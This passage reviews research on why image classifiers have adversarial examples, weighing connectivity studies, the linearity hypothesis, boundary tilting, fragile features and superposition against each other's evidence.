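Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, studied the adversarial examples within a fixed distance of one image. They ran PGD twice from different random starts and joined the two perturbations with a smooth curve, which they adjusted to keep the loss high. For 25 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every sampled point on the curves fooled the network, under both L2 and max-norm limits. A curve may pass through regions with several different wrong labels, so the experiment does not test whether a class region is connected. A nearly flat boundary would also produce this result, because a straight line between two points beyond a flat boundary stays beyond it.

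A connected region can still have a hole through it. Removing a line from three-dimensional space leaves the rest connected, but a loop around the missing line cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for this property by joining four images with the same predicted label into a loop and trying to fill it with a surface that stays in the class. They split the surface into smaller and smaller patches and moved any corner with the wrong label back into the class.

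Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 6,000 loops they tried on six ImageNet networks, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. When they tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole, it left the loop unfilled if the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but missed holes with half that radius or less. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for untrained ones. They count the other 643 as unresolved, not as evidence of holes, because a finer or longer search might fill them. The corners of the loops were ordinary dataset images, so these results describe the main body of each class and not the arms that adversarial examples occupy.

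### Holes in activation graphs

Gebhart and Schrater (2019) made the opposite claim in *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*. They argued that networks have "holes" that adversarial examples exploit, and that these holes are "effectively dense in the input space".

For each image, Gebhart and Schrater drew a graph of the network instead of testing labels across the input space. Every pixel and unit is a node, and each connection's strength is the size of its weight times the activation it carries. They added the connections from strongest to weakest and recorded how separate clusters formed and merged, a technique called zero-dimensional persistent homology. Persistent homology can also find loops and voids, but they left those out because their meaning for classification was less clear. They used "hole" to mean a place where a unit's output is zero and information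 stops flowing.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the graphs differed clearly between clean and adversarial images. Part of the difference may arise simply because the attacks lighten black pixels. A black pixel has the value zero and adds no connections, so an attack that lightens every black pixel slightly adds them all to the graph. One of the networks has 1,100 nodes, made up of 784 pixels and 316 other units. The graphs of Carlini–Wagner images contained all 1,100 nodes, while those of clean images contained 457 on average. If the 316 units appear in both, a clean image contributes about 141 pixels, roughly the number that are not black in an MNIST digit. Random noise clipped to the valid range would lighten about half of the black pixels and give about 780 nodes, close to the measured average of 765 for noisy images.

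A classifier trained on the graphs of clean images recovered the true class of 60 to 90% of the MNIST images produced by optimised attacks. The network's activations therefore still contain information about the original digit after the attack has changed the network's label, but this does not show the shape of the misclassified region.

The holes also differ from the pockets of 2013. A rectified linear unit in the first layer outputs zero throughout a half-space, which is a very broad region. A purely linear unit outputs zero only on a flat surface with no volume, and a finite number of such surfaces cannot be dense in the topological sense. In either case, a zero output does not mean that the network mislabels the input. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a later version of the paper, concludes more modestly that the method can provide insight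 into the existence of adversarial examples.

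## Whether broad regions show that linearity is the cause

Broad adversarial regions can have more than one cause, so they don't prove that linearity is responsible. Near the images that researchers have tested, the regions are mostly wide, and their boundaries are nearly flat in most directions. A linear score would produce regions like these. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence for the linear explanation, according to which networks are vulnerable because their scores change almost linearly with the input.

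### The inference and its premises

If a model's score is linear, then once a step along the gradient puts the wrong class ahead, a longer step increases its lead, so wrong labels persist along the line. Any other direction with a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss also leads to a wrong label if the attacker goes far enough. If two models have learned similar weights, the same step fools both. Goodfellow and colleagues reported long stretches of wrong labels, attacks that succeed with one crude step, and mistakes that different models share. They concluded that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples.

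Linearity implies these observations, but they support it only in comparison with other explanations. In 2014 the main alternative was that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. The long stretches of wrong labels count against this, and so do the shared mistakes, because two networks could share them only if their pockets were in the same places. But the observations can't distinguish linearity from other explanations that also make the regions broad.

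The measurements support the premises themselves fairly well. The line scan and the lengthened perturbations of 2013 show that wrong labels persist beyond the decision boundary. The perpendicular directions found in 2017 show that steps only weakly aligned with the gradient can produce adversarial examples, although the convolutional network had gaps between its adversarial directions.

Goodfellow and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it starts from. A single direction should then fool a model on many images. Tramèr and colleagues tested something close to this when they moved MNIST 3s and 7s along the difference between the two average digits, because that direction comes from the data and not from any model. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%:

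| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Their theorem shows that such a shift fools a model some of the time if the model computes features and applies a linear classifier to them, and if those features preserve the shift between the class averages well enough. All the models except the convolutional network met this condition. The condition concerns only one direction, so a model can meet it and still be far from linear in other directions, as the quadratic model is.

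### Agreement on the wrong class

Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. They made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, whose scores fall with distance from a stored template. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

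If we count every example that fooled the maxout network, the figures fall to 54.6% and 16.0%. Dividing each by the corresponding figure above gives the share of these examples that also fooled the second model, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. Examples made directly for the softmax classifier fool it almost every time. If the maxout network closely resembled a linear classifier, examples made for it should have fooled the softmax classifier nearly as often, assuming the same ε.

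Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would produce agreement only 11% of the time, but some of the agreement may come from the resemblance between digits rather than from the models. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, and any reasonable classifier would reflect that. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a strong linear component, but the resemblance between digits could explain it equally well. If so, linearity would be needed to explain only the extra 30 percentage points of agreement between the maxout network and the softmax classifier. Even this is a rough estimate, because the two percentages cover different sets of digits.

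Goodfellow and colleagues also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. The group misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made to fool just one. Networks of the same design therefore share many mistakes, so random quirks of individual networks can't be the main cause. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes, or all those that transfer between networks, but held that a significant proportion are consistent with linear behaviour being a major cause of transfer.

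### Vulnerable models with different mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether two accurate but vulnerable models must share adversarial examples. Models that use different pixels don't have to, because changing only the pixels one model uses has no effect on the other. The researchers looked for a less obvious case, in which both models take the whole image as input.

They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples with an L2 length of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. In this XOR pattern, neither pixel is informative alone, but the two together identify the digit.

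If the two pixel values are u and v, their product is positive for every 7 and negative for every 3, so a quadratic model can classify perfectly by the product alone. A linear model can only use a weighted sum, au + bv. If 7s appear equally often at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the sum at one point is the negative of the sum at the other, and the same is true of 3s at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The linear model therefore learns to ignore the two pixels and use the shape of the digit.

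After retraining on these images, each model could still be fooled by a small perturbation, but neither perturbation transferred to the other model. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both signs, but that leaves the product unchanged, so the attack must flip only one.) An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

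Both models can have broad adversarial regions. A quadratic model that used only the product would have its boundary where u = 0 or v = 0. Near any digit, this boundary is flat and extends without end in the directions of all the other pixels. Broad regions therefore need not be shared between models. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset has this property.

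In the same study, adversarial examples found within the exactly linear region around an image usually did not transfer to another network. An attack that searches only this region had failed on one fully connected architecture, but on a two-layer variant it found an adversarial example for 93% of the digits. Only 17% of these examples fooled a second network, compared with 95% of those made by a single gradient step. The difference may be partly due to the size of the perturbations, because the restricted search can stop at smaller ones.

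### Linear classifiers without the problem

Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier that does not have adversarial examples. If linearity alone caused them, every linear classifier with enough inputs should have them. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels. In both classes the left half is random static, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its weights were close to zero on the left and equal on the right, and it classified new images perfectly.

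To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn all 5,000 pixels in the right half mid-grey, an L2 change of about 35. The resulting image is halfway between the classes, and continuing in the same direction makes it a genuine member of the other class. The classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, but following its gradient produces no image that a person would label differently than the classifier does.

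Tanay and Griffin also disputed the argument from dimension. Adding pixels increases the effect of a perturbation on the score, but it also increases the score itself, so their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, and the perturbations were equally visible.

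This experiment limits how much dimension can explain. But enlarging an image adds pixels without adding much information, so a dataset with more independent detail might behave differently. The experiment also does not contradict the √d gap between random and adversarial perturbations, because that gap compares two kinds of perturbation at the same image size.

Linear classifiers trained on ordinary MNIST digits have adversarial examples, but Tanay and Griffin considered these a different and weaker phenomenon than the adversarial examples of deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier are easy to see and resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are almost invisible and look like fine noise.

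### A boundary tilted towards the data

They propose instead that the boundary separates the classes well but lies close to the data, because it has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Two dimensions are enough to show this.

Suppose one class has horizontal positions between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −0.5. All the points have vertical positions close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The natural boundary is the vertical axis, which is at a distance of 1 from the right-hand class's mean, (1, 0).

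Rotating the boundary about the origin by an angle θ turns it into the line x + z tan θ = 0, where x is the horizontal position and z the vertical one. Its distance from (1, 0) is cos θ. At θ = 89°, tan θ is 57.3 and the distance is only 0.017, but a point at x = 0.5 gets the wrong label only if z is below −0.0087, almost nine standard deviations from zero. The tilted boundary is therefore just as accurate on ordinary data, but an attacker needs a perturbation only 1/57 as long.

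The shortest perturbation is almost vertical, so it barely changes the point's horizontal position, which is the informative feature, but moves the point about 17 standard deviations away from the thin strip where the data lie. In an image, the vertical axis might be a pattern of fine detail that natural photographs rarely contain.

For data with a Gaussian spread in both directions, Tanay and Griffin derived the share of points that change label when the tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂:

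(1/π) × [arctan(q tan θ₂) − arctan(q tan θ₁)],

where q is the vertical standard deviation divided by the horizontal one. If q is 1/1000, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. If q is zero, no label changes at any tilt below 90°.

Everything beyond the tilted boundary gets the wrong label, so the adversarial region is a half-space. A line scan would find the wrong label at every distance past the boundary, and every direction aligned closely enough with the gradient would produce an adversarial example. Because the classifier is linear, these results cannot distinguish a tilted boundary from an untilted one.

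Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares an image with the average image of each class. On MNIST 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every training image exactly. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weak regularisation, the adversarial perturbations became smaller and noisier, more like those that fool deep networks. All these classifiers are equally linear, so linearity can't explain why some are much more vulnerable than others.

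They suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks come from a non-linear version of this tilting, caused by overfitting. Their own results complicate the claim about overfitting. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same spread before training, and chose the regularisation for the best performance, the angle was about 86° but the test error was only 1.2%. Here a strong tilt came with better accuracy on new digits. Transfer is also hard to explain by overfitting, because networks that fit the quirks of different training images should tilt in different directions. This is less of a problem if the tilt follows directions of low variance that the whole dataset shares.

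### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear explanation more literally. Its algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on a straight line where a rectified linear unit switches on or off. In the first layer, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once. The algorithm cuts the line at each crossing, then repeats the process on every segment in each later layer. This gives every linear piece along the line, including those that sampling would miss.

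Lines from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 photograph crossed an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces in three convolutional networks of increasing size, with some outliers excluded.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then examined the much shorter line from a test image to its fast gradient sign adversarial example. They divided the number of pieces by the line's length, did the same for a random perturbation of equal size, and took the ratio. The table gives the results for three MNIST networks. PGD training uses adversarial examples from the PGD attack, and DiffAI trains a network for provable robustness:

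| Training | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

In the ordinary network, a line in the gradient-sign direction typically crossed 36% more linear pieces than a line in a random direction, though about a quarter of the gradient-sign lines crossed no more. The adversarial image was in a different linear piece from the original, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

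They acknowledged that the explanation doesn't need exact linearity, only a gradient that stays roughly constant along the line. When they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the later pieces, the average error was more than 250%, which they counted as further evidence against the explanation.

### Many pieces and a nearly flat boundary

The number of straight pieces in a function's graph does not show how far the function departs from a straight line overall. Consider a graph made of 1,000 straight pieces, each 0.005 wide, with slopes that alternate between −1.5 and 3.5. The average slope is 1, and each piece's slope differs from it by 250%. But the graph rises by 5 over its total width of 5 and never strays more than 0.0125 from a straight line. If the label depended on whether the graph was above some height, it might switch back and forth near the crossing,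 but there would be a single broad region on either side.

In more dimensions, too, a boundary made of thousands of small flat facets can stay between two parallel planes that are close together. The noise results of Franceschi and colleagues require only that. So a network with many linear pieces can behave in random subspaces almost as if its boundary were flat.

The extra pieces in the gradient-sign direction are also consistent with a nearly linear network. A step that changes the output efficiently will usually change the inputs to many hidden units, so more of those inputs cross zero. The 36% increase in pieces is also small compared with the change in the score, which in a nearly linear MNIST network would be roughly 20 times as large for a gradient-sign step as for a random step of the same length.

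The error of 250% is harder to dismiss, but its meaning depends on which gradient was measured. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, which changes size even when the scores are exactly linear. For a logistic classifier that is 99% sure of the right answer, this gradient becomes 50 times as long as the image moves to the boundary, without changing direction. If the comparison used the loss gradient, the error could be large even if the scores were exactly linear.

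Other evidence does show that nonlinearity matters. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks with many steps outperform single-step ones. This is hard to explain by linearity, because recomputing the gradient would help an attacker little if the scores were exactly linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines, so the robust networks were more linear. This does not necessarily contradict the linear explanation, because a constant function is also linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that a network with a hidden layer can be constant near each training point and still give different answers at different points, which a purely linear model cannot do. Such a network would have few pieces near an image and strong non-linearity farther out. A network is vulnerable when a steep slope continues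 far enough to change the label, whether or not small bends interrupt it.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tried to test whether linearity is the cause by training MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy under attack did not change consistently with weight decay, but confidence did, and the researchers concluded only that linearity is related to high confidence in wrong answers. However, weight decay is a questionable way to vary linearity, because it makes slopes smaller, and reducing a function's slope does not make it less linear.

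### Features that are predictive but fragile

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise from the data. Images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. In Barati and colleagues' summary of the definition, the label y is +1 or −1, and f(x) is the strength of some feature in image x. The feature is useful if f(x) tends to have the same sign as y, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is non-robust if an adversarial perturbation substantially lowers this average.

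In one experiment, researchers trained a network on deliberately mislabelled images. They perturbed each image towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. The network still classified clean images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are real evidence for the class in ordinary images.

An invented example shows how such features produce broad regions. Suppose that each of 784 pixels is on average 0.05 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.05 darker in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. One pixel barely helps to tell the classes apart, but the sum of all the differences from mid-grey averages 39.2 or −39.2, with a standard deviation of 14, so its sign gives the right class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 towards the other class reverses all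 the averages, and the classifier is then wrong 99.7% of the time.

The boundary in this example is flat, and the adversarial region is a half-space. Models trained on different samples would learn nearly the same rule, so their mistakes would transfer. The example would reproduce all the observations of 2014, and many small changes add up, as in the linear explanation. But no classifier could be more accurate on these data than the linear one, and a more flexible model would help only if it gave up some accuracy to ignore the fragile pixels. Broad regions could therefore have at least three causes, which can occur together: scores that are too linear, a boundary that has tilted towards the data, and features that are predictive but fragile.

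### The causal debate in 2025 and 2026

Salvatore and colleagues reviewed linearity, boundary tilting, fragile features and several other proposed causes of adversarial examples in 2026 and found no consensus. They favour a geometric explanation, in which the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class has far too many dimensions and so comes close to every image. In a toy model with the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the typical distance between a random point and an ellipsoid fell from about 22 to about 7 as the ellipsoid's dimension increased. But 7 is still far longer than the perturbations that fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, some of which average less than 0.4, so dimension alone does not bring the classes close enough, at least in this model.

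Another recent proposal is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so activating one slightly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps with a target feature add up. This resembles the linear explanation, but the small contributions come from overlapping features inside the network instead of from pixels.

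Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. Vulnerability generally increased with superposition, except for a dip where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs, and adversarial training reduced superposition. On ResNet18, an ImageNet network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and had to estimate superposition indirectly. They consider superposition a major factor but can't say how much of the vulnerability it explains.

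Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, present a case that separates superposition from linearity. In their task, each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers can recompute the true label after an attack. Their main network is entirely linear but has fewer hidden units than classes, which forces the classes to overlap. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two hidden units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

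A linear network with one hidden unit per class could compute the totals exactly and would have no adversarial examples. So the crowding causes the vulnerability in this case, even though the boundary between any two classes is flat. Linearity also didn't guarantee that models would share mistakes. In the synthetic experiments, transfer between models rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements the other explanations.

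*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this proposal with fragile features, arguing that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less superposition. The researchers tested this on a synthetic dataset in which they had chosen which features were robust. The network dropped exactly the non-robust ones, but nobody has a list of which features are robust in photographs.
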